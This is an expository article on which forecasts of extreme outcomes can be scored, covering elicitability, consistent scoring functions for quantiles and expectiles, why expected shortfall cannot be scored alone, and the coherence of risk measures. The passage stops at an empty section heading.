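# Elicitability of tail forecasts: which forecasts of extreme outcomes can be scored and compared

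## What does it mean to score a forecast of an extreme outcome?

A feature of a probability distribution is elicitable if there is a penalty for forecasts that a forecaster can minimize, on average, only by reporting the feature's true value. The mean and the median are elicitable. Elicitability matters to people who forecast rare, large losses, such as a bank's risk managers or the engineers who decide the height of a flood wall. They often describe the tail of a distribution, meaning its most extreme outcomes, with a single number, and some of the numbers in common use are not elicitable.

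One outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a tail forecast. Suppose a bank forecasts that it will lose more than 90 on only one day in ten, and the next day it loses 40. That loss could follow a good forecast or a bad one. To evaluate a forecaster, we collect many forecasts with the outcomes that followed, calculate a penalty for each pair, and average the penalties. A lower average counts as better. Elicitability concerns the choice of penalty, because a badly chosen one can rank a poor forecaster above a good one, however long the record.

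### Whole distributions and single numbers

The most complete forecast is a probability distribution over all possible outcomes. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to such a forecast, and it is proper if forecasters can never lower their expected penalty by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe in. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this condition as S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P, where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty for reporting P when outcomes come from Q. An early example is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.1, the expected Brier score is 0.09 + (p − 0.1)². A forecaster who reports 0.1 therefore has an expected penalty of 0.09, while one who reports 0 has an expected penalty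 of 0.10, which is only slightly worse.

Many forecasters report a single number, called a point forecast. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) attributes this to decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. To judge a point forecast, one has to know which feature of the distribution it represents. Such a feature is called a functional, a rule that assigns one or more numbers to a distribution. Examples are the mean and the level that outcomes exceed one time in ten. A scoring function S(x, y) gives the penalty for the point forecast x when the outcome is y. Gneiting criticizes the literature for failing to distinguish scoring functions from scoring rules.

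Suppose a loss Y is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. (Outcomes are losses throughout, so larger is worse and the tail is the upper end.) If the penalty is the squared error (x − y)², the expected score of a report x is (x − 50)² + 833, which is lowest at the mean, 50. If the bank asks for the level that losses exceed one time in ten, a forecaster who correctly answers 90 has an expected score of 2,433, which is worse than the 833 for a forecaster who ignores the question and reports 50.

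Squared error is thus a good penalty for a mean but not for a quantile. A scoring function is consistent for a functional if reporting the functional's true value minimizes the expected score, and strictly consistent if no other report does. A functional is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function.

Each definition refers to a class of distributions, the set from which the true one may come, and the choice of class matters when outcomes can be extreme. Gneiting notes that squared error is strictly consistent for the mean only among distributions with a finite second moment, the average of Y². If the tail is too heavy for that, the expected squared error is infinite for every forecast, so the true mean scores no better than any other. Here, subtracting y² from the score solves the problem. The resulting score, x² − 2xy, gives the same difference between two forecasters on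 every outcome, and its expected value is finite whenever the mean is. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, uses a general version of this adjustment to show that the mean is elicitable among all distributions with a finite mean.

Elicitability is easier to achieve when the class of possible distributions is narrow. If everyone knew that losses were uniform between 0 and some unknown maximum, every quantile and every tail average would be a constant multiple of the mean, so a score for the mean would work for all of them. A proof that some functional is not elicitable therefore applies only to classes broad enough to allow different tail shapes.

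### Three numbers for a tail

Let τ be the probability that an outcome falls in the tail, with τ = 0.1 for the uniform loss.

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that Y exceeds with probability τ, which is the quantile at level 1 − τ. For the uniform loss, it is 90. Banks usually quote 1 − τ rather than τ, so they call τ = 0.025 the "97.5% level". VaR marks where the tail begins but does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. If the example stayed the same below 90 but the top tenth of the probability were spread evenly between 90 and 1,000, VaR would still be 90.

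Expected shortfall (ES), also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. It is 95 for the uniform loss and 545 for the altered one. VaR does not reflect such differences, which according to Brehmer was one of the drawbacks that led to the introduction of ES. ES is not elicitable on its own, but Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* that a strictly consistent score exists for VaR and ES together.

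Newey and Powell introduced the expectile, a less familiar measure, in 1987. It depends on how far losses fall above and below it, whereas a quantile depends only on the probability on each side. At the 0.9-expectile x, 0.9 times the expected amount by which losses exceed x equals 0.1 times the expected amount by which they fall short of x. For the uniform loss, the two expected amounts are (100 − x)²/200 and x²/200. The 0.9-expectile is therefore 75, where the first amount is 3.125 and the second is 28.125, nine times as much. It is lower than the VaR of 90 because the level 0.9 means something different in the two cases, and a quarter of all losses exceed 75. The expectile equals 90 at a level of about 0.988.

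The formulas for all three depend on the sign convention. Brehmer, like many writers on finance, works with returns, so losses are negative and the tail is the lower one. A minus sign makes the risk a positive number.

### Why the score must match the question

Gneiting showed in a simulation how far a mismatched score can mislead. The outcome is a volatile daily asset value, Y = Z², where Z is normal with mean zero and a variance σ² that changes from day to day. Each day's variance is 0.05, plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.20 times the previous day's Z², so turbulent days cluster and the long-run average variance is 1. Three forecasters each predict the next day's value 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process and the current variance, and reports the true conditional mean, σ². The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05, so named because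 a high asset value is good news. Their average scores were as follows, where relative error is the size of the miss divided by the forecast.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The statistician has the lowest squared error, as she should. The pessimist, who never looks at the data, has an absolute error a hundredth lower than hers, and the optimist has the lowest relative error.

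The statistician scores poorly because she reported the mean, not because she lacked knowledge. The report that minimises expected absolute error is the median. Squaring a normal variable produces many small values and a few very large ones, so the median is 0.455σ², less than half the mean, and the outcome falls below the statistician's forecast on about 68% of days. The pessimist's forecast is usually far below the median, but the two forecasts have almost the same expected absolute error. On a day when σ² is 1, that error is 0.968 for the statistician's report of 1 and 0.962 for the pessimist's 0.05. Reporting the median would reduce it to 0.857.

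Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows but also learns the scoring function beforehand, and reports whatever minimises its expected value. Under absolute error he reports 0.455σ² and his average error is 0.86, much lower than anyone else's. Under relative error he reports 2.366σ² and his average error is 0.75. His two forecasts differ by a factor of about five, even though his beliefs about the asset are the same.

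Practitioners have the same problem. In three of the four surveys of business forecasting that Gneiting tabulated, the most popular measure was absolute percentage error (the size of the miss divided by the outcome), used by 44% to 52% of respondents. In the simulation, a forecaster scored on that measure does best by forecasting a number as close to zero as possible. The US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census on five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting called minimising these last two at once an impossible task, because they are consistent for different functionals.

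Gneiting allows two remedies. The person requesting the forecast can announce the scoring function in advance, so that forecasters can work out their best report as Mr. Bayes does. Or they can name an elicitable functional, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and use a scoring function that is consistent for it. Many people who commission forecasts do neither. Gneiting quotes a 2009 complaint by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that users ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best".

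Brehmer treats the two remedies as equivalent solutions to one problem, which is fair if the person in charge is free to choose. If a regulation or contract requires a particular tail measure, only the second remedy is available, and it works only if the measure is elicitable.

### Origins of the idea

The theory began with the problem of keeping forecasters honest. In 1950 Glenn Brier, writing for meteorologists, looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and in 1956 John McCarthy stated propriety in its present form. Leonard Savage worked out in 1971 which scoring functions are consistent for the mean. The general notion for other functionals goes back to Kent Osband's unpublished 1985 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Providing Incentives for Better Cost Forecasting*. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) considers a planner who hires an agent of unknown expertise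 to forecast a mean. The planner can verify neither the precision of the forecast nor the agent's cost of refining it, and has to design a payment that encourages both an honest answer and a sensible amount of research. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham coined the word "elicitable" in 2008. Gneiting's 2011 journal paper brought these results together, added the proof for ES, and introduced elicitability into the debate over which risk measure banks should use.

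### Two separate questions

Whether a strictly consistent score exists for a given tail functional is a mathematical question. The answer depends on the functional and the class of distributions, not on the amount of data. The existence of such a score does not guarantee that a record of realistic length is enough to tell a better forecaster from a worse one, because strict consistency concerns expected scores, while real forecasters are compared by their average scores over a finite record. Waghmare and Ziegel add that even with an infinite record, the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on which proper rule is used.

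When rare events make up much of an expectation, a sample average can stay far from it for a very long time. Gneiting's simulation is an example. The statistician's expected squared error is twice the long-run average of σ⁴. That average is about 5.6 for the parameters of the process, so her expected score is about 11.1. Over 100,000 days her average score was 5.07, less than half of that. The difference comes from bursts of volatility so rare and so large that a run of this length will usually contain too few of them. Banks work with much less data. Coelho (2026) points out in *Comparing tail forecasts* that a 250-day window at the 97.5% level contains about six losses beyond VaR even when the VaR forecast is accurate.

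## What makes a quantile or an expectile elicitable?

Suppose a functional T has the same value t for two distributions, F₀ and F₁. If T is elicitable, it must also have the value t for every mixture F_λ, in which an outcome comes from F₀ with probability 1 − λ and from F₁ with probability λ. Some functionals fail this condition, so they cannot have a strictly consistent score.

The proof takes two lines. Let S be a strictly consistent score for T, and let S̄(x, F) be the expected score of a report x when outcomes come from F. An average over a mixture is the mixture of the averages, so

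S̄(x, F_λ) = (1 − λ) S̄(x, F₀) + λ S̄(x, F₁).

The report t minimises both terms on the right, so it also minimises the left side. By strict consistency, T(F_λ) is the only minimiser of the left side, so t = T(F_λ).

The distributions for which T equals t form a level set of T. Elicitable functionals have convex level sets, a result that goes back to Osband's thesis. Quantiles meet this condition. For example, the uniform loss between 0 and 100 falls below 90 with probability 0.9, and so does the altered loss from the previous section, whose top tenth of probability stretches from 90 to 1,000. Any mixture of the two therefore also falls below 90 with probability 0.9.

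The variance fails this test. Brehmer calculates that when two distributions have the same variance but different means μ₀ and μ₁, mixing them with weights λ and 1 − λ increases the variance by λ(1 − λ)(μ₀ − μ₁)². For example, a sure loss of 0 and a sure loss of 100 both have variance zero, but a fair coin toss between them has variance 2,500. If every distribution in the class has mean zero, the extra term vanishes and the variance is elicitable, because it is then the mean of Y². Gneiting notes that the sum of two different quantiles generally fails the test too, although each quantile is elicitable on its own.

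### Equations for the quantile and the expectile

Quantiles and expectiles have more in common than convex level sets. Each is the solution of an equation in which some expected value equals zero. An identification function is a function V(x, y) whose expected value is zero exactly when x is the true value of the functional. For the quantile at level 1 − τ, we can use

V(x, y) = 1{y ≤ x} − (1 − τ),

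where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. The expected value of V is F(x) − (1 − τ), where F(x) is the probability of an outcome no larger than x. For the uniform loss with τ = 0.1, this is x/100 − 0.9, which is zero only at 90.

For the a-expectile, the corresponding function is

V(x, y) = |1{y ≤ x} − a| (x − y).

The first factor is 1 − a when the outcome is at or below the forecast and a when it is above. The expected value of the whole function is zero at the forecast where the two weighted amounts from the previous section are equal. For the uniform loss with a = 0.9, that forecast is 75. When a = 1/2, the function is (x − y)/2, which is half the usual identification function for the mean.

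Both expected values are negative when the report is too low and positive when it is too high. For the quantile, this is because F increases. For the expectile, raising x increases the expected amount by which outcomes fall short of x and reduces the expected amount by which they exceed it. The quantile equation has no solution if F jumps past 0.9, and many if F is flat at 0.9. An expectile is unique if the mean is finite.

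We can use an identification function to detect that a forecaster is wrong on average, but not to rank forecasters. For a 90% quantile, the average of V over a record is the share of outcomes at or below the forecasts, minus 0.9. For the uniform loss, a forecaster who reports 100 on nine days out of ten and 0 on the tenth would get an average of exactly zero, despite never giving a useful forecast. To rank forecasters we need a score, which we build from V next.

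### When convex level sets are enough

For a functional that consists of a single number and varies smoothly with the distribution, convex level sets are sufficient for elicitability. Nicolas Lambert proved this for finite sets of outcomes. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014), in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties*, extended it to distributions with bounded densities, for example on an interval. Their theorem has two conditions. The functional must be continuous, so that two distributions that assign nearly the same probability to every event have nearly the same value. And from any distribution, it must be possible to raise or lower the functional by an arbitrarily small change to the density. Under these conditions, the following are equivalent:

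- The functional has convex level sets.
- It has an identification function.
- It is elicitable.
- It has a score whose expected value rises as the report moves away from the true value in either direction.

The hard part is getting from convex level sets to an identification function. For a fixed value t, if T is continuous with convex level sets, the distributions with T below t form a convex set, and so do those with T above t. These two sets do not overlap, so under suitable conditions a hyperplane separates them. A hyperplane in the space of distributions is the set of distributions under which some function of the outcome has expected value zero. That function is the identification function V(t, y), and integrating it over t gives a score.

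The separation argument provides a function for each t but does not show how these functions vary with t. The last step integrates them, which requires some regularity in t. Lambert's 2012 attempt to extend the theorem to infinite outcome sets failed at this step. Steinwart and colleagues could not repair his argument, so they proved the regularity another way.

When losses have no upper limit, even the mean fails the continuity condition. Moving a probability of 1/n to a loss near n raises the mean by about 1, but hardly changes the probability of any event when n is large. The theorem therefore does not cover the mean of an unbounded loss. The mean is still elicitable with the score x² − 2xy from the previous section, and a similar score works for expectiles.

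### The mode

The mode, the point where a density is highest, shows why the theorem needs a continuity condition. Its level sets are convex, because if two densities both peak at x, so does any mixture of them. Yet in 2014 Claudio Heinrich proved that the mode is not elicitable among all distributions with densities. This was the first known example of a non-elicitable functional with convex level sets.

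Heinrich's proof used densities with a very tall, very narrow peak that contains almost no probability, so that even a large sample might include no outcome near the mode. Real data rarely look like that, but Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that the mode is not elicitable even when every density in the class is continuous and has a single local maximum. The mode also has no identification function for this class.

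Suppose a loss is uniform between 0 and 100 except for a slight hump in its density at 20, so that its mode is 20. A strictly consistent score for the mode must then give the report 20 a lower expected value than the report 80. As the hump flattens, the distribution approaches the uniform one, so in the limit 20 scores at least as well as 80. Starting with a hump at 80 gives the opposite inequality, so the two reports have the same expected score under the uniform distribution. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler apply this argument to many intervals and conclude that the score cannot depend on the report, apart from exceptional outcomes of probability zero, and therefore cannot be strictly consistent.

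The problem arises because an imperceptible change in the density moves the mode from 20 to 80. It does not arise for discrete outcomes, where a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one elicits the mode. For continuous outcomes, Gneiting describes a substitute. A penalty of 0 for forecasts within a distance c of the outcome and 1 for all others elicits the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that contains the most probability, which is close to the mode if c is small.

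### From an identification function to every valid score

Osband also showed how to find all the scores for a functional. His principle, in one dimension, is that every smooth, strictly consistent score has the slope

dS/dx = h(x) V(x, y),

where h does not depend on the outcome. Gneiting explains this with an outcome that has only two possible values, b with probability p and c with probability 1 − p. Suppose x is the true value of the functional for this distribution. Then pV(x, b) + (1 − p)V(x, c) = 0, by the definition of an identification function. The expected score has its minimum at x, so its slope there is zero, and the slopes of S satisfy the same equation as V. Therefore the ratio of the slope of S to V is the same at b as at c. Since b and c were arbitrary, the ratio depends on x alone. If V is negative for reports that are too low and positive for those that are too high, h cannot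 be negative. It may be zero at isolated points but not on a whole interval.

To find the quantile scores, write h as the slope of an increasing function g. While the forecast is below the outcome, V is −(1 − τ), so raising the forecast lowers the score at the rate (1 − τ)g′(x). Above the outcome, V is τ, and the score increases at the rate τg′(x). Integrating, and giving a perfect forecast a score of zero, we get

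S(x, y) = (1{y ≤ x} − (1 − τ)) (g(x) − g(y)).

Every smooth, strictly consistent score for the quantile has this form with g strictly increasing, apart from an added term that depends only on the outcome and so does not affect comparisons.

The simplest choice, g(x) = x, gives the pinball score. With τ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 per unit when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it is below. If the forecast is 90, a loss of 40 scores 5 and a loss of 98 scores 7.2. Steinwart and colleagues show that, on a bounded interval, pinball is the only one of these scores that is convex in the forecast, apart from scaling and added terms that depend only on the outcome. Convexity helps with estimation because a convex function has no false minima where the algorithm that fits a model could get stuck.

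The pinball score can also measure a monetary cost. Suppose a hospital pays C for each bed it prepares and loses L for each patient who needs a bed but doesn't get one. Its cheapest plan is to prepare enough beds that demand exceeds them with probability C/L. With C = 1 and L = 10, this is the 90% quantile of demand, and the extra cost compared with perfect foresight is ten times the pinball score. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) derives the quantile level from this cost ratio.

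If g is the logarithm, the score for positive outcomes depends on the ratio of forecast to outcome. A bounded g keeps the expected score finite however heavy the tail is, so quantiles are elicitable even among distributions with an infinite mean, which have no expectiles.

For the mean, V is x − y. Writing h as the second derivative of a convex function φ and integrating gives

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

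Savage found these scores, which are known as Bregman functions. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. For positive outcomes, φ(x) = −log x gives y/x − log(y/x) − 1, which some econometricians prefer for volatility forecasts because tests based on it are better at detecting differences between forecasters.

The expectile scores are Bregman functions with one side weighted more heavily than the other:

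S(x, y) = |1{y ≤ x} − a| (φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)).

With φ(x) = x², this is an asymmetric squared error. For a = 0.9, it equals 0.9 times the squared error when the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 times the squared error otherwise.

The principle also describes how to estimate a functional from data. Navas (2026) points out in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* that minimising the average of any strictly consistent score leads to the same equation, which sets the average of V to zero, and only the weight h(x) differs between scores. Every positive h corresponds to some score when the functional is a single number, but when it has several components, h is a matrix and most choices of it correspond to no score. Navas studies outcomes that are shares adding up to one, such as the composition of a rock sample, and several ways of averaging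 them based on different notions of distance. With three or more shares, one of these averages has essentially a single smooth consistent score, the squared distance. Others have none, although they have identification functions. Having an identification function is therefore not generally equivalent to being elicitable when a functional has several components.

### The cost of a wrong quantile

Osband's principle also gives the expected penalty for a wrong forecast. At a report u, the slope of the expected quantile score is g′(u)(F(u) − (1 − τ)). If the true quantile is t, integrating from t to x gives

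E S(x, Y) − E S(t, Y) = ∫ₜˣ (F(u) − (1 − τ)) dg(u),

where dg(u) means that each stretch counts in proportion to how much g rises over it. The integral is positive on both sides of t. Above t, F(u) exceeds 1 − τ, and below t it is smaller but the integral runs backwards.

For the uniform loss and the pinball score, F(u) − 0.9 is (u − 90)/100, so the expected score of a report x between 0 and 100 exceeds that of the true quantile by (x − 90)²/200. The true quantile has an expected score of 4.5. A report of 80, which losses exceed on two days in ten instead of one, has an expected score of 5.0. The forecaster who alternates between 100 and 0 passes the average test on V but has an expected score of 9.0, twice that of the true quantile.

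The formula also shows how the tail's shape affects the comparison. The table gives the expected pinball excess of several reports for the uniform loss and the altered loss, which have the same 90% quantile.

| Report | Excess, uniform loss | Excess, altered loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 185 | 9.0 | 0.5 |

For the altered loss, a report of 185, more than double the true quantile, has about the same expected score as a report of 80, because so little probability lies between 90 and 185 that F stays close to 0.9 throughout. For small errors, the pinball excess is approximately half the squared error multiplied by the density at the true quantile, and that density is low in the far tail. The expected score of the true quantile also rises from 4.5 to 45, because the losses above 90 now exceed it by much more. The score is still strictly consistent,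 but reporting 100 instead of 90 raises the expected score by only about one part in eight thousand.

If two reports are on the same side of the truth, the formula gives the closer one a better expected score, whatever g is. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call this property order-sensitivity. For a single number, it follows from strict consistency if the functional changes continuously as one distribution gradually replaces another in a mixture. Quantiles and expectiles do so under mild conditions. If the two reports are on opposite sides of the truth, which one scores better can depend on g.

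### Interval scores in epidemic forecasting

The largest public use of quantile scores is probably in forecasting epidemics. Teams that predict weekly cases or deaths usually submit intervals rather than whole distributions. According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), two common rules for scoring whole distributions, the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), cannot be calculated directly from these intervals, but the interval score can. Suppose a forecaster gives a central interval from l to u, so that the outcome should fall inside it with probability 1 − α, and below l or above u with probability α/2 each. The interval score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the interval if the outcome falls outside it.

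The interval score is a rescaled sum of two pinball scores, with the endpoints l and u as forecasts of the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. If the outcome y lies between them, the pinball score is (α/2)(y − l) for the lower endpoint and (α/2)(u − y) for the upper one, and the two add up to (α/2)(u − l). If the outcome is above u, the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u), and the case below l is similar. Multiplying the sum by 2/α gives the interval score in every case. For the uniform loss, the central 80% interval runs from 10 to 90. An outcome of 98 has pinball scores of 8.8 and 7.2, which add up to 16. The interval score is the width of 80 plus 10 times the miss of 8, which is 160, or ten times the sum of the pinball scores.

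The weighted interval score combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score k)] / (K + ½).

Each weighted interval term in the sum equals the sum of two pinball scores, and ½|y − m| is the pinball score of the median. So the weighted interval score is twice the average pinball score over all 2K + 1 quantiles. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* notes that, with these weights, it approximates the CRPS. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many teams, both adopted interval scoring. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater measurements, describes the weighted interval score as the field's de facto standard and splits it into three parts, one for interval width, one for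 outcomes above the intervals and one for outcomes below them.

The usual choice is K = 11, with α running from 0.02 to 0.9, which gives 23 quantiles between the 1% and 99% levels. Only three of them, at 95%, 97.5% and 99%, concern the worst 5% of outcomes. Two teams that agree on all 23 get the same score even if one expects far worse outcomes beyond the 99% level. A planner who cares most about a severe wave can give the upper quantiles more weight, because a sum of consistent scores with positive weights is still consistent. But the planner can't drop the sum altogether, because Fissler and Ziegel proved that, for sufficiently rich classes of distributions, every strictly consistent score for several quantiles is a sum of scores for the individual ones.

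### What an expectile means

Anyone can check a quantile forecast by counting how often losses exceed it. An expectile is defined by a ratio of expected amounts. Suppose a firm sets aside capital x against a loss Y. The firm has money left over if Y is less than x and a shortage if Y is greater. When x is the a-expectile, the expected amount left over is a/(1 − a) times the expected shortage, or nine times for a = 0.9. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes, 2026) cites the corresponding interpretation in finance, where the expectile is the capital that must be added to a position to reach a required ratio of expected gains to expected losses.

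The ratio reflects information about severity that the quantile leaves out. With capital of 90, the expected amount left over is 81 times the expected shortage for the uniform loss, but only about 0.89 times for the altered loss. The firm would need capital of about 306 to bring the ratio to nine for the altered loss. The 0.9-expectile therefore rises from 75 to about 306 when the tail lengthens, while the 90% quantile stays at 90.

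The drawback of an expectile is that its level a does not correspond to a fixed frequency. The share of losses above the 0.9-expectile is 25% for the uniform loss, but about 19% for a normal distribution, 13% for an exponential one and below 8% for the altered loss. A manager told that the 0.9-expectile is 75 cannot work out how often to expect a larger loss without knowing the rest of the distribution. Checking the forecast also requires adding up the amounts by which losses fall above and below it, rather than counting exceedances, and a single huge loss can dominate the total.

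An expectile also depends on outcomes outside the tail. If every uniform loss below 50 became zero, the 90% quantile would still be 90, but the 0.9-expectile would fall from 75 to 71, because the firm would have more money left over on good days. Fernandes and colleagues count this dependence as an advantage, since an estimate can then draw on all the data rather than on a few extreme losses. It is a drawback for someone who wants a forecast of the tail alone, because two forecasters can agree about large losses and still report different expectiles.

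Fernandes and colleagues tested how precisely expectiles can be estimated for cryptocurrencies, whose returns have heavy tails. Their method estimates current volatility, divides each past return by its own estimated volatility, and finds the expectile of the results. They proved that error in the volatility estimates affects the expectile estimate even in large samples, and derived margins of error that account for it. For one-day forecasts at the 1% level, the intervals expressing estimation error were 11% to 51% wider for value-at-risk than for the expectile, and 122% to 184% wider for expected shortfall. Part of this difference may arise because an expectile is less extreme than a quantile with the same nominal level, and so easier to estimate. A normally distributed loss exceeds its 99% quantile 1% of the time and its 0.99-expectile about 4% of the time.

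## Why can expected shortfall not be scored on its own?

Expected shortfall (ES) does not have convex level sets, as two losses show at τ = 0.1. Loss A is 10 for certain, so its ES is 10. Loss B is 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The worst tenth of B's outcomes is half 20s and half zeros, so its ES is also 10. If a fair coin decides between A and B, the resulting loss is 20 with probability 0.025, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.475. Its worst tenth is one quarter 20s and three quarters 10s, so its ES is 12.5.

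Every elicitable functional has convex level sets. ES does not, so it has no strictly consistent score. The same is true for continuous distributions. If we spread each outcome over a narrow band, the ES values hardly change, and a slight shift makes the first two equal again.

Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, credits Stefan Weber with the first example of this kind. Weber published it in 2006 while studying how risk assessments should change as information arrives. Gneiting drew the conclusion that ES forecasts cannot be scored on their own. He suggested that this might partly explain why so few researchers had written about evaluating ES forecasts, when many had written about VaR.

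### ES as a minimum

A formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev shows where the extra 2.5 comes from:

ES(F) = min over v of { v + E[max(Y − v, 0)] / τ }.

We can read v as money set aside in advance, with a charge of 1/τ, here 10, for each unit of loss beyond it. The expected total cost is lowest when v is the VaR. For any fixed v, the cost in braces is an expected value, so the cost for a mixture is the average of the costs for its two components.

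| v | Cost for A | Cost for B | Cost for the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |

The minimizing v is 10 for A and 0 for B, but the coin toss requires the same v for both. The ES of a mixture is therefore never below the average of the separate ES values, so ES is concave under mixing. It equals that average only if both components have a minimizing v in common, which means they share a quantile. The uniform loss and the altered loss from earlier sections both have a VaR of 90, so the ES of their equal mixture is 320, the average of their separate values, 95 and 545.

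The expression in braces equals the mean of Y plus 1/τ times the expected pinball score of v. For the uniform loss, the mean is 50 and the lowest expected pinball score is 4.5, so ES is 50 + 45 = 95. VaR is the value of v that minimises the expected score, while ES depends on the minimum score itself. Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in general and note that researchers have paid much less attention to minimum values than to minimisers.

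The variance cannot be scored on its own for the same reason. It is the minimum over c of E[(Y − c)²], which is reached when c is the mean, so two distributions with different means have different minimizing values of c.

### Scoring in two steps

If everyone knew that the VaR was c, ES would be c + E[max(Y − c, 0)]/τ, the mean of a known function of the outcome, so squared error could elicit it. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, call a functional conditionally elicitable if it can be elicited once the value of some other elicitable functional is fixed. ES meets this definition with VaR as the other functional, and the variance does with the mean.

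For ES, the first step scores the VaR forecast with the pinball score. The second step takes that forecast as given and scores the ES forecast with squared error, using only the days when the loss exceeded the forecast VaR.

The second step cannot rank forecasters who disagree about VaR. Suppose one forecaster correctly reports a VaR of 90 and an ES of 95, and another reports 99 and 99.5. The second forecaster's ES is 4.5 too high, yet her expected squared error in the second step is 0.08, against 8.33 for the first, because losses between 99 and 100 vary much less than losses between 90 and 100. Her expected pinball score is worse, 4.9 against 4.5, but that score measures only her VaR forecast. Emmer and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a forecast this way may not lead to the best choice of model. Fissler and Ziegel's joint score avoids the split by scoring VaR and ES together.

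### Coherence

If ES is so awkward to score, one might simply choose another measure. The difficulty is that people who set capital requirements have other demands. In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions for a risk measure ρ, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all of them:

- Monotonicity: if one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to a loss adds the same amount to its risk.
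- Homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two positions never creates extra risk.

VaR violates the last condition. Suppose a bank makes two loans of 100. Each defaults independently with probability 0.08, and a default loses the whole amount. With τ = 0.1, each loan has a VaR of 0, because its probability of default is below 0.1. The probability of at least one default is 1 − 0.92² = 0.154, so the VaR of the two loans together is 100.

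| Measure | One loan | Sum for two loans | Both loans combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| ES | 80 | 160 | 106.4 |
| 0.9-expectile | 43.9 | 87.8 | 64.6 |

If the bank lent the whole 200 to one such borrower, its VaR would fall back to 0. A limit on VaR would therefore encourage the bank to concentrate its lending.

How much VaR's lack of subadditivity matters depends on the losses. According to Emmer and colleagues, VaR is subadditive for normal and other elliptical distributions when τ is below one half, and in the far tail for independent losses with the same power-law distribution, provided the mean is finite. They conclude that the failure may not be serious in many applications. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, add that a well-known textbook counterexample no longer holds above the 98% level. But subadditivity can still fail at more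 extreme levels. At τ = 0.02 it no longer fails for the two loans above, but it does for two loans with a default probability of 1.5%.

### The only coherent measures with a score

Ziegel proved that the only law-invariant risk measures that are both coherent and elicitable are the expectiles at level 1/2 and above. A law-invariant measure depends only on the distribution of the loss, and the expectile at level 1/2 is the mean. Bellini and Bignozzi (2015), in *On elicitable risk measures*, reached the same conclusion under weak technical assumptions about the score.

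To see why the level matters, let ℓ(z) be az when z is positive and (1 − a)z when it is negative. The a-expectile of Y is the x for which E[ℓ(Y − x)] = 0. If a is at least 1/2, ℓ is at least as steep for positive z as for negative z, so ℓ(u + v) ≤ ℓ(u) + ℓ(v). Let x₁ and x₂ be the expectiles of two losses, Y₁ and Y₂. Then E[ℓ(Y₁ + Y₂ − x₁ − x₂)] is at most 0, so the expectile of the combined loss is at most x₁ + x₂. Below level 1/2 the inequality is reversed, so combining losses never reduces the total risk as measured by the expectile.

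Even the largest possible loss, which is a coherent measure, is not elicitable. Ziegel compares a certain loss of *a* with a loss that equals a larger amount *b* with tiny probability *q* and *a* otherwise. The correct report for the second loss is *b*, so *b* must score better than *a* however small *q* is. As *q* approaches zero, it follows that *b* scores at least as well as *a* even when the loss is certain to be *a*. This contradicts strict consistency, which requires the correct report, *a*, to score strictly better.

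Dropping homogeneity allows a wider choice of risk measures. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) replaces homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity, which means that a blend of two positions is no riskier than the corresponding average of their risks. It proves that law-invariant convex measures with convex level sets are generalised shortfall measures. Such a measure is the smallest capital m for which the expected value of some increasing function of Y − m is at most zero. For example, the function eᶻ − 1 gives the logarithm of E[e^Y]. This measure is elicitable, but doubling a position can more than double its risk.

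### Distortion risk measures

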